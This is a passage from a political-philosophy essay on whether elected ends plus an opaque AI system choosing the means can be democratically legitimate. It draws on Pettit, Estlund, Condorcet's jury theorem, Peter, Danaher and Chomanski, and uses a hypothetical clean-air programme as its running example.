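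Gutmann and Thompson's remarks about experts suggest that a vote on the ends isn't enough. They say citizens may rely on experts who describe the basis for their conclusions in terms citizens can understand, if citizens also have independent grounds for trusting them, such as a good record. The system has a good record, but nobody can describe the basis for its conclusions. Gutmann and Thompson also rule out appeals that rest only on the authority of revelation, "whether divine or secular in nature", and an unexplained order from a very reliable machine looks close to secular revelation.

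Secret intelligence is a partial precedent for relying on reasons the public can't see. Gutmann and Thompson think a government may use it if there are good reasons for the secrecy and people can challenge the evidence later. People later challenged the evidence on Iraq and found it inadequate. Opacity is harder to excuse in this way, because the numbers in the files on the cement works will still be unreadable ten years after the closure.

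The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to any arrangement that requires what she calls blind deference, in which citizens do as others decide without any control over the decisions. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), she argues that handing decisions to experts, or to small groups of citizens chosen at random, bypasses everyone else's judgement. People who can only obey can't see the laws as their own. Lafont also argues on practical grounds that a society can't reach its goals if it leaves its citizens behind, because many goals depend on what citizens believe and do. If the people in the valleys don't see why they should give up their stoves, they may burn wood at night.

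Citizens who choose the ends by an equal vote keep some control, so they defer less than citizens in Lafont's worst case. But they would still defer blindly about everything the system decides between votes. For deliberative democrats, a vote on the ends is therefore not enough. Even the vote on clean air would be defective if nobody had argued about the target beforehand.

AI could still help people deliberate. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, discuss systems that summarise thousands of opinions and identify unexpected agreement. They recall Isaac Asimov's story *Franchise*, in which a computer interviews a single voter and then decides who will run the country. They reject using AI this way because they think no collective will exists independently of the procedures people use to find it, so a machine has nothing to measure and enforce. They would treat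 AI summaries as a compass that citizens can consult while deciding for themselves. A summary of the arguments over the stove ban would fit this role as long as it did not have the force of law.

### Contesting a decision that nobody can explain

Pettit (2004) is more willing to take decisions away from elected politicians. *Depoliticizing Democracy* begins with electoral boundaries, which many countries leave to independent commissions because politicians would draw them to suit themselves. Pettit thinks similar bodies should handle other decisions on which elections distort people's judgement. During the 1988 American presidential campaign, George Bush attacked Michael Dukakis, the governor of Massachusetts, over a terrible crime by a prisoner on temporary release. The state's crime figures compared well with those elsewhere, but one vivid case mattered more than the statistics. Pettit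 would have an expert and representative commission oversee sentencing, with parliament keeping ultimate control from a distance.

Pettit considers this democratic because he thinks the purpose of democracy is to make government follow considerations that everyone accepts as relevant in public debate, not to impose the people's single collective will. Such considerations include general prosperity or a complaint that a policy makes life hard for the poor. Elections help bring forward policies that these considerations support, but they also let through policies that serve only a majority or a few insiders. To stop those, Pettit says, citizens must be able to contest decisions before independent bodies, with some prospect of success.

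Pettit compares citizens to newspaper editors, who don't write the articles but control what appears. An editor sometimes rejects or changes a piece. More often, writers avoid what they expect her to reject. She shares responsibility even for an article she leaves alone, because she could have stopped it. Citizens can control laws in the same ways without writing them.

The clean-air system seems a promising candidate for this treatment because it doesn't have to win elections. Governments often favour constituencies that could swing an election, and a minister choosing which cement works to close might spare the one in a marginal seat. But Pettit's electoral commissions work under strict guidelines that all parties have accepted, and they face a public outcry if they can't give persuasive reasons for a boundary. The system can't give reasons, so it is unclear what a citizen would be contesting.

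The owner of the closed works could contest quite a lot before a tribunal. She might show that somebody entered the wrong dust reading for her chimney, and the government would then have to correct it and run the system again. She might show that the measures together exceed the spending cap. She could also ask the tribunal to compare the closure with an alternative, such as closing the dirtier works and reopening hers. If forty more people would die each year under the alternative, the government has a reason for the closure that everyone can recognise, even if nobody knows how the system arrived at it. If no more people would die, the tribunal should ask why the owner has to bear the loss.

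Such a comparison needs a forecast, and the best forecaster may be the system whose decision she is challenging. Independent epidemiologists could check its estimate, though they might not be able to tell forty lives from none. Statisticians could also look for patterns across hundreds of measures. If works owned by the system's maker were closed far less often than similar works, that would be good evidence of bias even if nobody found the cause.

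She can't show that the system closed her works for a bad reason. If a human official had closed them, she could ask for his notes and discover that he disliked her or had confused her works with another. This matters to Pettit, who wants to stop policies that only look as though public considerations support them. Even if forty lives really are saved, the system might have picked her works because of a quirk that will harm somebody else next year.

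The tribunal also has to be willing to rule against the system. If the judges always defer to the system's record, appeals can't succeed and citizens have no real power as editors. The law could give judges a rule that doesn't require them to forecast better than the machine. For instance, they could have to cancel any closure that the government can't justify with an estimate of lives saved that outside experts find credible. This test would block some good measures, and a supporter of Pettit would have to accept that.

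The other kinds of editorial control are weaker than they look. Engineers could train the system on the tribunal's past rulings, and it would tend to avoid measures that the judges cancel, as a writer anticipates her editor. But the same training might favour measures whose victims never appeal because they are poor or can't find a lawyer. Appeals would fall without the measures becoming easier to justify. People also can't object to mistakes they have no way of noticing, so their silence is poor evidence of consent.

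For Pettit, then, a vote on the ends isn't enough by itself, but a vote together with effective appeals might be. He could accept opacity when a tribunal can judge a measure by its effects, but he would have much more trouble with it when the only justification lay in reasoning that nobody can reconstruct.

### A say for the people affected

Appeals come late, after a decision has taken effect and, for example, inspectors have sealed a stove. In *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, Wielinga and Buijsman (2024) argue that people affected by an AI system should have a say while others are still deciding how to build and use it. Many calls for democratic AI are instrumentalist, meaning they rest on the claim that it produces better outcomes. Wielinga and Buijsman instead argue from how people should relate to each other, taking their main ideas from the political philosopher Iris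 Marion Young.

Young calls it domination when some people can determine the conditions of your actions and you have no such power in return. Her definition of oppression includes institutions that stop people from developing their abilities or from expressing their perspective where others can listen. Wielinga and Buijsman conclude that a system doesn't dominate citizens if an elected government ordered its use, because citizens then took part indirectly. But the system may still oppress them. For example, the clean-air government might have a good mandate and never have heard from the valley families who cook on wood stoves.

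Wielinga and Buijsman also deny that a general law settles everything it leaves open. They argue that a law allowing generative AI if its output is watermarked isn't a democratic decision to let companies replace translators with it. Likewise, a vote to halve deaths from air pollution doesn't settle whether people may heat their homes with wood. This is a strong reason to think a vote on the ends isn't enough, but it fits awkwardly with what they say about domination. The clean-air law explicitly lets the system choose any measure within the spending cap. Either that authorises the ban on wood stoves, or a law has to be more specific, and they don't say how specific.

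The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich objects that democratising AI is redundant where democratic institutions already exist, and that it takes time and money that the most disadvantaged people don't have. Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge this burden and suggest paying participants and involving them mainly in decisions about whether and how to use a system, which demand less work than helping to design it. In response to the charge of redundancy, they argue that existing laws leave some questions undecided and that lawmakers have ignored the interests of some groups. They doubt that majority voting alone can protect those groups, so they ask for representation that gives people's views real weight.

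Wielinga and Buijsman base their case partly on an experiment by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues (2019), in which groups used an algorithm to divide goods. Participants thought the algorithm was fairer after they were allowed to discuss and change its proposal, although 80% of the groups kept the original division. Explaining how the algorithm worked didn't make them think it was fairer. Participants may have valued being heard for its own sake, or, as Wielinga and Buijsman admit, they may have discovered that they couldn't improve on the algorithm's proposal.

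### When losers accept the result

Political scientists call the willingness of people on the losing side to accept a decision as fair losers' consent. Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tested whether AI could increase it. They recruited 181 people in the United States through an online platform and asked them to vote on three proposals about work. One would raise the federal minimum wage to 30 dollars an hour, another concerned the use of race and gender in hiring, and the third concerned whether companies should strongly prefer domestic applicants.

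The researchers assigned participants to four groups. The first had a 45-minute spoken interview with an AI system about their lives and opinions, and later explored a map of other people's views. The second had only the interview, the third had only the map, and the fourth only voted and saw the result. The map placed each interviewee by how much a language model predicted they would support the proposal. Participants could click on people to read about their experiences and hear recordings of their voices. Everyone then learned that the decision had gone against them.

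Among people who had no interview, the map had large effects, raising trust in the outcome by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of the decision by 0.77. It may also have made them more willing to comply, but that effect was smaller (0.34) and narrowly missed statistical significance. The interview made people feel more heard, by 0.51, but had little effect on most other measures. It also seems to have weakened the map's benefit. Among interviewees, the map raised trust by only an estimated 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that interviewees had invested more in the process and so took losing harder.

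The map had no detectable effect on people's support for the policies and didn't clearly make them more willing to talk to one another. The study was small, used paid participants, and couldn't separate the effect of the voices from the effect of the other features. Still, it is reasonable evidence that people accept defeat more easily when they can see who disagreed with them and why. A clean-air government could use something similar to show valley residents how smoke affects their neighbours.

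But the vote result in the experiment was simulated. The researchers wanted everyone to lose, so they set each person's result against that person's own vote and selected the profiles on the map to match. A supporter of the higher minimum wage saw a crowd that mostly opposed it, while an opponent saw a crowd that mostly supported it. This was a sensible way to study losing, and no real policy depended on it. However, the map therefore raised trust in decisions that no fair count of votes had produced. One participant wondered whether the percentages were real, then felt reassured on hearing their own recording among the profiles, even though the percentages were simulated.

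A government could use the same kind of map to win acceptance for a result it had fixed in advance. Its citizens might report that they trusted the process and felt heard, but they would be wrong about how the government had treated them on every account of fair procedure. People can also misjudge a fair process. Those who only voted and saw the result tended to find the process hollow, and they would probably have said the same about an honest count presented with as little detail.

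## What if legitimacy needs both a fair procedure and a tendency to decide well?

Even if the count is honest and everyone knows it, the clean-air country could still choose badly. Estlund's coin-toss objection was that fairness alone can't explain why people want a vote. In his own theory, epistemic proceduralism, a legitimate procedure must also tend to get things right. But he doesn't conclude that whoever is right most often should rule.

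### A verdict that binds when it is wrong

*Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (Estlund 2009) explains the theory by comparing democracy with a jury. If a properly run jury acquits a man, his neighbours have a moral duty not to punish him themselves, and if it convicts him, the jailer has a moral duty not to release him. Within limits, these duties hold even when the verdict is wrong. Otherwise every jailer would have to judge his prisoners' guilt for himself and release those he thought innocent.

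Not every procedure could create such duties. A trial has witnesses, cross-examination, lawyers for both sides and jurors who must discuss the evidence, which all make it more likely that the guilty go to prison and the innocent don't. If the court chose its verdicts at random, it is hard to see why a jailer should be obliged to carry them out. So a verdict binds because of the procedure that produced it, and the procedure can make verdicts binding partly because it tends to find the truth. Estlund thinks democratic laws bind people in the same way.

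On a correctness theory, only correct decisions are legitimate. Suppose a parliament passes a hundred laws and gets sixty of them right. The other forty are then illegitimate, and citizens who disagree about which forty those are will also disagree about which laws the police may enforce. On Estlund's theory, any of the hundred can be legitimate unless it is too unjust.

A correctness theory also demands a lot of citizens who lose a vote. Rousseau thought that a citizen outvoted in a well-run assembly should conclude that he was mistaken. On Estlund's view, he can still think the majority was wrong, because the vote gives him a moral reason to obey but needn't give him a reason to change his mind. To show how odd Rousseau's demand is, Estlund imagines a deck of a thousand cards, each with a moral claim on it. You know that 999 of the claims are true. You have no firm view on assisted suicide,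 and you draw the claim that it is sometimes permissible. Estlund doubts that you now have good reason to accept this, though it would be irresponsible to dismiss a trained physicist on a question of physics. He admits that the example is puzzling, since someone who thinks a claim is almost certainly true and still won't accept it does sound confused. But his theory doesn't need to solve the puzzle, because it doesn't require the losers to defer to the majority's moral judgment.

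The theory still has to explain where the duty to obey comes from, since most people never agreed to their government. Estlund argues that wrongly refusing to agree can have the same effect as agreeing, which he calls normative consent. Suppose a friend has helped you a lot lately, badly needs help with his garage, and asks you to work under his direction for an afternoon. If it would be wrong to refuse, Estlund thinks you have to do as your friend asks even if you do refuse, though your friend may not force you. A society without public criminal justice would be a humanitarian disaster, so Estlund thinks it would be wrong to refuse the authority of a decent jury system, and wrong for similar reasons to refuse that of a democracy that decides reasonably well. This step is easy to doubt, because you might owe your friend an afternoon's work without having to obey his directions about how to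 do it.

### The best procedure that everyone can accept

The theory implies that, among the procedures no one could reject from a reasonable point of view, we should use the one that decides best, as long as it beats chance.

Estlund prefers to talk of "qualified" points of view. He never gives a full list of what disqualifies one, but craziness and viciousness do. If a man objects to equal votes because he thinks his race should rule the others, his objection doesn't count. But a view can be mistaken and still qualify. Estlund thinks that even if the pope had a direct line to God, it wouldn't follow that the state could force atheists to live by Catholic doctrine. A justification fails if any *possible* qualified view would reject it, even if nobody holds that view today.

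With some invented figures, the rule works like this:

| Procedure | Chance of a good decision | Acceptable to every qualified view? |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.50 | Yes |
| Equal vote after public debate | 0.60 | Yes |
| Extra votes for graduates | 0.70 | No |

The coin toss fails because it is no better than chance, and the extra votes, which John Stuart Mill proposed, fail because reasonable people could reject them. That leaves the equal vote, even though it isn't the most accurate procedure in the table. Estlund accepts this and never claims that democracy decides better than every alternative.

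### Why the wise don't get to rule

Anyone who values good decisions has to explain why the best decision-makers shouldn't be in charge. The case for epistocracy appears in much the same form in Estlund's book and in Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's critique of it, *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012):

1. Some political decisions are better than others, by standards that don't depend on how anyone votes.
2. A small number of people know better than the rest which decisions those are.
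3. People who know better what to do should have authority over people who know less.
4. Therefore, the few who know better should rule.

Estlund accepts the first two premises. To deny the first, he would have to say that civil rights campaigners were confused when they thought they were fighting for better laws. The second is hard to deny because nearly everyone thinks that some people have terrible political judgement, which implies that others have better judgement. This premise doesn't require anyone to be infallible, and it can be true even if nobody agrees on who the wise people are.

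He rejects the third premise. He calls the move from "she knows best" to "she may give orders" the expert/boss fallacy. Someone can always say to the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor, for example, may know exactly which operation you need, but her right to perform it comes mainly from your consent.

An epistocrat will answer that question by saying that the expert should be boss because things will go better. Estlund's other reply is that this answer relies on a ranking of citizens that some people can reasonably reject. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), he points out that even if Catholics are right about what the laws should be, this doesn't make them everyone else's legitimate bosses. He then puts economists in place of Catholics and finds the argument no better. He calls such comparisons between the politically wise and everyone else invidious,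 and conjectures that none would be acceptable to all qualified views.

One objection is that reasonable people also disagree about whether majority rule decides well, so if any reasonable doubt rules out a procedure, it should rule out democracy too. Estlund answers that democracy does need a justification, but epistocracy needs an additional one. Under majority rule, the majority rules the minority on each decision, but the members of both groups change from one vote to the next. Unequal votes formally and permanently subject some people to the rule of certain others. If nobody can justify that extra subjection to everyone, people have to do without it. This is a decent reply about ranking citizens, but it doesn't show that every reasonable person would think majority rule decides better than a coin flip.

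Jason Brennan tries to avoid the fallacy. According to *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, he accepts that expertise isn't a sufficient reason to give one person power over others, but argues that uninformed and irrational voters shouldn't have that power either. A defendant can object to a drunken juror without claiming that sober people have a right to rule. Brennan also has a point that an ignorant majority imposes its will on people who never agreed to it. But to keep incompetent voters from the polls, somebody has to write an exam and decide who failed. This ranks citizens again, and a reasonable person could reject the questions, the pass mark or the examiners.

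### Condorcet's jury theorem

Some defenders of democracy would rather argue that the public *is* the expert. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved that a large group can be far more reliable than its members. Suppose n voters (an odd number, to avoid ties) choose between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter picks the correct one with probability p. Then the probability that the majority is right is

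P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. With three voters and p = 0.6, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. Together that makes 0.648, slightly better than one voter alone. As the group grows, the advantage grows too:

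| Each voter's chance of being right | 3 voters | 101 voters | 10,001 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.648 | 0.98 | almost 1 |
| 0.51 | 0.515 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| 0.40 | 0.352 | 0.02 | almost 0 |

The theorem assumes that there are only two options, one of which is right, and that voters choose the option they believe is right, not the one that suits them. It also assumes that each voter is more likely than not to be correct and that their errors are independent, so one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

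Estlund doesn't think democracy can rely on this. Politics often offers more than two options, and even when a ballot has only two, the best one may have been eliminated much earlier. Voters also have to beat chance by a real margin. If a thousand voters are each right 51% of the time, the formula gives only about a 0.73 probability that they reach the right answer, not the near certainty Estlund describes in his illustration. Above all, he doubts that voters beat chance on every question. People can easily do worse than chance if they consistently apply a bad system of beliefs, as people in a racist society do on questions about race.

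The bottom row of the table is a strong argument against voting on technical means. Suppose the clean-air country asked its citizens which of two cement works does more harm. Many would choose the one with the big white plume, which might be mostly steam, rather than the one emitting fine, invisible dust. If that impression leaves each voter with a 40% chance of being right, a majority of 101 voters will choose the wrong works 98% of the time, and a majority of the whole electorate will do so almost every time.

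Votes on ends look more promising, because people learn what matters to them from ordinary life. If that gives each voter a modest advantage over chance, a large electorate is very likely to choose correctly. But this holds only if there is a correct answer about ends and voters don't share a prejudice. Arneson's Protestant majority would pick the wrong end at every election. The theorem shows that a majority vote magnifies voters' tendency to choose well or badly, but it doesn't show which tendency they have when they choose ends.

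Correlated errors can make a majority vote unreliable even when the average voter is competent. Suppose that on four questions out of ten, voters have good information and each is right with probability 0.9. On the other six, they have all read the same misleading story and each is right with probability 0.4. The average is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.6. But a majority of 101 voters is almost always right on the four good questions and right only 2% of the time on the six bad ones, or about 41% overall. That is worse than one voter picked at random (60%) or a coin toss (50%).

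The same applies to machines. If three systems are each right 90% of the time and make unrelated mistakes, their majority vote is right 97% of the time. The majority vote is right only 90% of the time if all three learned from the same data and make the same mistakes.

Estlund relies on discussion instead. It breaks the theorem's assumption of independence, but it can raise everyone's chance of being right. In a well-known four-card logic puzzle, about 15% of people find the answer alone, and up to 80% find it after arguing in groups. Political debate is messier, and Estlund doesn't expect it to resemble a seminar, but he only needs it to do better than chance. He also refuses to lower the standard just because voters may never meet it. That is consistent, but it means some actual democracies may not be legitimate.

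Voting on ends has another difficulty, which has nothing to do with competence. Suppose no plan can halve the deaths, stay under 40 billion dollars and keep every cement works open, and three voters each give up a different one of these goals:

| Voter | Halve the deaths? | Stay under 40 billion? | Keep every works open? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cara | No | Yes | Yes |
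| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each voter is consistent, but the majority has asked for something impossible. Estlund discusses a similar case, in which a committee votes on whether to grant an academic tenure, and isn't worried by it. He compares a democracy with a panel of doctors. If the panel's majority votes lead to the best treatment, a patient needn't care whether those votes form a consistent opinion. The comparison works when the same procedure also picks the treatment. If the public votes only on ends and leaves the rest to a machine, the machine has to choose an end itself by dropping one of the three goals.

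### A ruler that ranks no citizen above another

Estlund's replies were about rule by people. Danaher extends the epistocrat's argument to any algorithm that people favour because it seems to have better access to good results. Donahue pursues a similar question in a paper on AI epistocracy. The clean-air system would overrule both a professor and a bus driver, so adopting it doesn't seem to involve an invidious comparison between them.

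In his later paper on epistocratic paternalism, Estlund describes democracy as roughly symmetrical subjection, in which no one has a legal power over another person that the other lacks in return. A system that no human controls would preserve this symmetry, just as it would leave citizens equal on Viehoff's account.

The owner of the cement works can still ask what makes the system boss. Estlund's acceptability test covers all coercive power, not only power that rests on a ranking of citizens. His point about extra subjection may even count against the machine, because a voter who loses one vote can win a later one, whereas citizens are subject to the system's measures and have no power over it unless they can withdraw its powers. So a machine removes one ground for reasonable rejection, but its supporters still have to show that there are no others.

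Their best argument is the system's record. Estlund thinks people can judge a political system partly by how well it avoids evils that no reasonable view would dismiss, such as famine, epidemic and genocide. Deaths from dirty air nearly belong on that list, and people with very different values can agree on how to count them. Suppose a programme run by human experts has an even chance of meeting its target. If the system were no better, it would meet at least twenty-eight of thirty targets less than once in two million tries. Nobody has evidence this good that elections do better than chance. Estlund only conjectured that no undemocratic arrangement could be shown, in a way acceptable to all qualified views, to serve justice better than democracy does, and a machine with a public, audited record might be a counterexample.

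A critic can accept those figures and reply that meeting the target isn't the same as serving justice, since the target left out the 3,000 homes. Some views that seem reasonable would also reject the machine however long its record grew. Someone might think, for example, that only a person who can feel the weight of the decision may order another person out of her house. That view may be wrong, but it is neither crazy nor vicious, and under Estlund's test a single qualified objection is enough to defeat a justification.

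Relying on auditors could also bring back the ranking of citizens, because most people can't check thirty public-health programmes and have to believe the statisticians who did. This is less damaging than it looks, because the comparisons Estlund rules out concern people's wisdom about what politics should achieve, and a claim to be good at counting deaths is much more modest. His deck of cards example also supports this, since he thinks people should normally defer to a physicist about physics.

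The paper *Authority and Expertise* offers an objection to expert rule that doesn't need an acceptability test. An expert's authority is supposed to make up for your own unreliability, but it can't if obeying the expert leaves you with much the same problem you started with. Someone who knows no economics is hardly better off choosing between two economists who disagree than choosing between their policies. A single clean-air system with an audited record does well by this standard, because reading a table of results is far easier than working out where dust travels. Five rival systems, each with flattering figures from its own maker, would leave the citizen with her original problem.

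### Does a vote on the ends complete the case?

Estlund calls a system democratic when the people subject to its laws and policies actually authorise them collectively. On a generous reading, the clean-air voters did this. They chose the goal, their law gave the system its task, and they can take that task away. Landa and Pevnick (2019) argue that a well-functioning representative democracy already produces a form of rule by the knowledgeable, in a way that escapes the usual objections to epistocracy. A supporter of the system could claim the same for a machine that voters choose and can remove.

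If that is right, Estlund's rule can require the use of the machine, because it selects the most accurate of the acceptable procedures. In the hypothetical case used earlier to test instrumentalism, letting a machine choose the means nearly doubled the chance of a good result. If both arrangements were acceptable to every qualified view, a country that chose the means itself would be using the wrong procedure under that rule.

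The best reply from the other side starts from Estlund's own comparison with a jury. A judge tells the jurors what the law is, and they decide whether the defendant broke it. Their verdict wouldn't have the same force if they also made up the crime. The system acts like a jury keeping to its role when it bans lorries before dawn, but not when it trades homes for lives or drops one of three incompatible goals, because the voters never asked it to decide those questions.

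This second argument seems stronger, but even if it is right, the system may still choose between measures that differ only in how well they serve the goal, provided that someone else decides which measures those are. All other choices require a further decision, after the vote on the ends, that people can accept.

A superintelligence would decide more accurately, but the test of acceptability would stay the same. For Arneson, a machine that became better than the public at choosing ends would have a claim to choose them. For Estlund, reasonable citizens could still decline to be ruled by a machine that was right about 999 moral questions in a thousand. Giving up that much accuracy would be a serious loss, and Estlund doesn't claim that equality must always outweigh it. But in his theory, accuracy alone never gives an expert the authority to rule.

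### Peter on when to defer to those who know

The philosopher Fabienne Peter has defended two quite different positions on legitimacy. One, pure epistemic proceduralism, uses no independent standard of a good decision. A decision is legitimate if it comes from a process that treats people fairly both as citizens and as participants in an inquiry. A machine's accuracy is then irrelevant, because accuracy requires a right answer that exists apart from the process. Legitimacy would depend on whether the valley families got a proper hearing before anyone banned their stoves, and a vote on the target alone wouldn't give them one.

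She also raises a dilemma for views like Estlund's. If a town wants a new bridge and the only open question is whether the planned bridge would stand up, the town engineer can work that out, so a vote would be pointless and possibly dangerous. But where nobody can work out the right answer, it is hard to see how anyone could know that votes tend to find it. The comparison with famines and epidemics gives Estlund a partial reply. People can check how a procedure does on easy cases and hope that it does as well on hard ones, though that hope is weakest for disputes over values, where they need it most.

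In *The Grounds of Political Legitimacy* (2023), Peter gives knowledge a much bigger role. She considers an elected government that fails to protect its people from climate change, and argues that legitimacy depends partly on how decisions respond to the evidence about what there is most reason to do. Hollebrandse (2025), in *Democracy, Legitimacy and Expertise*, explains that Peter's book puts two grounds of legitimacy in a strict order. The first is cognitive political authority, which someone has when their knowledge of the right decision is enough better than other people's that those people should defer to them. The second applies if and only if nobody has such authority.

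Peter now thinks political decisions should defer to those who know, but only where the evidence is good enough to establish that they do. Where the evidence leaves the right decision open, which she calls epistemic underdetermination, no one has the authority that comes from knowing, and the decision has to respect citizens' disagreements. *Against Political Cognitivism* (2024), a conference paper, argues that underdetermination is a more powerful problem than Peter allows, and that knowledge can't be a ground of legitimacy at all.

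For Peter, whether citizens should decide a question by vote depends on whether evidence or experts can settle it, not on whether it concerns ends or means. If the evidence showed beyond serious doubt that a target would leave children with damaged lungs for no good reason, a majority vote wouldn't be enough to make the target legitimate. A question about means could still need a vote if the experts had no way to settle it. The clean-air system has a fair claim to authority on where dust goes and whom it kills, because people can test its forecasts against the deaths that follow. They have no such test for whether a hundred lives a year are worth 3,000 homes, so on Peter's later view that choice belongs to the citizens, including the families who live in those homes.

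## Must citizens be able to follow how the means were chosen?

Suppose the clean-air country takes Peter's advice. Citizens decide how many homes a saved life is worth, and the system chooses only between measures that differ in how well they serve the agreed goal. The system still closes one cement works and spares a dirtier one, and nobody can find out why. Danaher thinks this opacity threatens the system's right to decide. Other writers disagree about how much the public has to understand, partly because they have different kinds of explanation in mind.

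Even if the system is opaque, the government can explain its goal to the owner of the closed works and show her evidence from earlier programmes that the system is reliable. But she asked for the reasons for a particular measure, and neither the goal nor that evidence provides them. The dispute is mostly about whether legitimacy requires more than explaining the goal and showing that the system is reliable.

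### The argument from opacity

Danaher's argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to take part in them and to comprehend them.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms leaves people less room to do either.
3. Therefore, reliance on algorithms threatens the legitimacy of decision-making procedures.

He supports the first premise with Estlund's theory, which he reads as requiring that people can understand the reasons behind a procedure. But Estlund's own model is the jury, and juries usually give no reasons for their verdicts. People can understand why a country uses juries, and can watch the witnesses give evidence, without learning why the jurors believed one witness over another. So Estlund's theory seems to require only that people can understand the procedure as a whole. It takes a further argument to show that they must also be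 able to understand how whatever makes the decision reaches it.

In the second premise, Danaher expects governments to start with systems that are easy to follow and, because they like the results, gradually move to systems that nobody can follow. He borrows the phrase "invisible barbed wire" from the writer Evgeny Morozov, who worried that people would accept hidden controls on their behaviour in return for slimmer waistlines and cleaner air. Programmers also tend to build new algorithms on top of old ones that other teams wrote, so even someone who understood each piece would need a lot of time to work out how they interact.

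Whether the second premise stays true depends on how well developers can understand their own models, and in 2026 they still don't seem to understand them very well. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) describes modern machine learning as statistical inference that lay people can't follow and experts often can't either. He adds that published documents about a model's data and limits help outsiders but don't remove the opacity of the model itself. This is thin evidence about the newest systems, because Abiri is a legal scholar and relies partly on an article from 2021. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, the philosopher Seth Lazar had already noted some progress in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the parts of a neural network do. If that research succeeded, engineers might be able to give the owner her reason after all.

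Danaher says that algorithms threaten legitimacy, not that they always destroy it, and he wants to weigh the loss of comprehension and participation against better results and sometimes fairer procedures. He discusses the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's argument that automation can protect minorities from officials' unconscious bias. Zarsky suggests that privileged people dislike automated profiling because they can't count on it to be biased in their favour. Danaher doesn't endorse Zarsky's argument, since programmers can build the same biases into software, but he thinks careful design could reduce them. An opaque system might treat the owner more fairly than a minister would, though she would have trouble confirming it.

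### Is it enough to know the purpose?

Danaher thinks a government that respects citizens as moral equals can't use a system to coerce them unless they can examine and criticise the factors that make it work. They don't need to know every detail, but they do need more than the general rationale. He rejects the view that people only need to know roughly what a system does and why, as the workers in Amazon's warehouses do. On that view, if software selects people for tax audits, it might be enough to know that it looks for likely evaders, without knowing which factors lead it to pick somebody.

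In the tax example, citizens learn the purpose, but nothing suggests that they chose it. The appeal to moral equality is less straightforward for the owner of the cement works, because she had an equal vote on the purpose. Nobody imposed an end on her as if her opinion didn't count. Nobody else can follow the system either, so there are no insiders who know why she lost her business and won't tell her.

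But she voted on a total, and her complaint is about who bears the burden. Suppose the system tends to select works with few union members for closure, because such works shut faster and with less trouble in its training data. Voters never approved that factor, and many would be appalled by it. People can help choose a goal as equals and still be treated as less than equals in its pursuit. So Danaher is right that a purpose and a general rationale aren't enough, even when the public chose the purpose.

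It is less clear that the owner has to understand the factors. Equality seems to require that they be acceptable and that she have good grounds for believing they are. Testers could change the union figures in a thousand simulated cases and see whether the closures changed. If the closures stayed the same, she would have good evidence that this factor played no part, even if she never learned which factors did. She would need many such tests, and nobody can test for a factor that nobody has thought of. Understanding a system therefore has a real advantage over testing it, but the difference is one of degree.

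### Do citizens understand human decisions any better?

Chomanski distinguishes a strong and a weak version of the premise about comprehension. On the strong version, a decision has no legitimacy at all if people can't comprehend it and take an informed part in it. On the weak version, which he finds more plausible, their inability to do so is only a reason to think the decision less legitimate, and other reasons can outweigh it. Legitimacy then comes in degrees, and a government has to justify using a system that nobody understands. The clean-air country ought to use an equally good system that people could follow, if one existed. If the opaque system saved 3,000 more lives a year, the country might have a good enough excuse for using it.

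Chomanski first argues that comprehension is harder to achieve than it looks. He imagines a city that must consult the public before changing a law and holds the meeting somewhere people can reach only by helicopter. Everyone is allowed to attend, but the city can't seriously claim to have consulted them. Similarly, he argues, a government can't call an algorithm comprehensible just because anybody could follow it after long and expensive training. Governments often use algorithms to make decisions about poor people, who are the least able to afford that training.

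Even people who are able to follow how the means were chosen have little reason to do so, as Downs's argument about rational ignorance implies. Some local governments tried to involve residents in planning through mapping software. This didn't increase participation, probably because learning the software took more effort than residents expected it to be worth.

Chomanski then argues that human decision-makers are not much easier to understand. He tells a series of stories about Queen Oona, who judges criminal trials. She is harsher when she is hungry or her polo team has lost, and studies suggest real judges may be too. A sage advises her on each defendant's guilt but never explains the advice. Independent auditors find that Oona is more accurate with the sage's advice, and that the sage alone is more accurate still.

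To consider whether Oona should simply defer to the sage, Chomanski imagines a different Oona, who has become just as accurate as the sage through experience but sometimes can't say how she knows. Most people would welcome that improvement. If so, he thinks, they should also welcome Oona's deferring to the sage, since the accuracy is the same and the reasons are missing in both cases.

Chomanski also cites evidence that judges' stated reasons are unreliable. In one study of bail hearings, judges said they considered a complex set of factors, including the defendant's ties to the community, but their decisions tracked the prosecutors' recommendations. He concludes that critics have been comparing real machines with ideal humans. Real voters know little about how their governments decide anything, so they may have little to lose from algorithms.

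The bail study supports this less well than it seems to. Researchers found out what the judges were doing and could state it in one sentence, so defence lawyers could object that judges were deferring to the prosecution. After a year with the clean-air system's files, the engineers still can't give the owner a similarly short explanation.

The comparison with ignorant voters also leaves out the protection they get from people who know more. Christiano's mechanisms protect people who never read the tax code, because somebody else reads it and can warn others about problems. If nobody can understand a system, a citizen loses that protection even though she knows no less than before.

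Oona's trials are also an unusually easy case for deference. The defendant either committed the crime or didn't, so auditors can at least sometimes discover who was right. Even then, measuring accuracy can be difficult. Chomanski mentions a study that found a well-known American tool for predicting reoffending did no better than people without expertise. Later researchers got the same result, then found that the tool did better when they changed the experiment's set-up. A queen is also an odd test case for a theory about citizens' participation, because her subjects had no say before the sage arrived.

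### Whose duties does an opaque system break?

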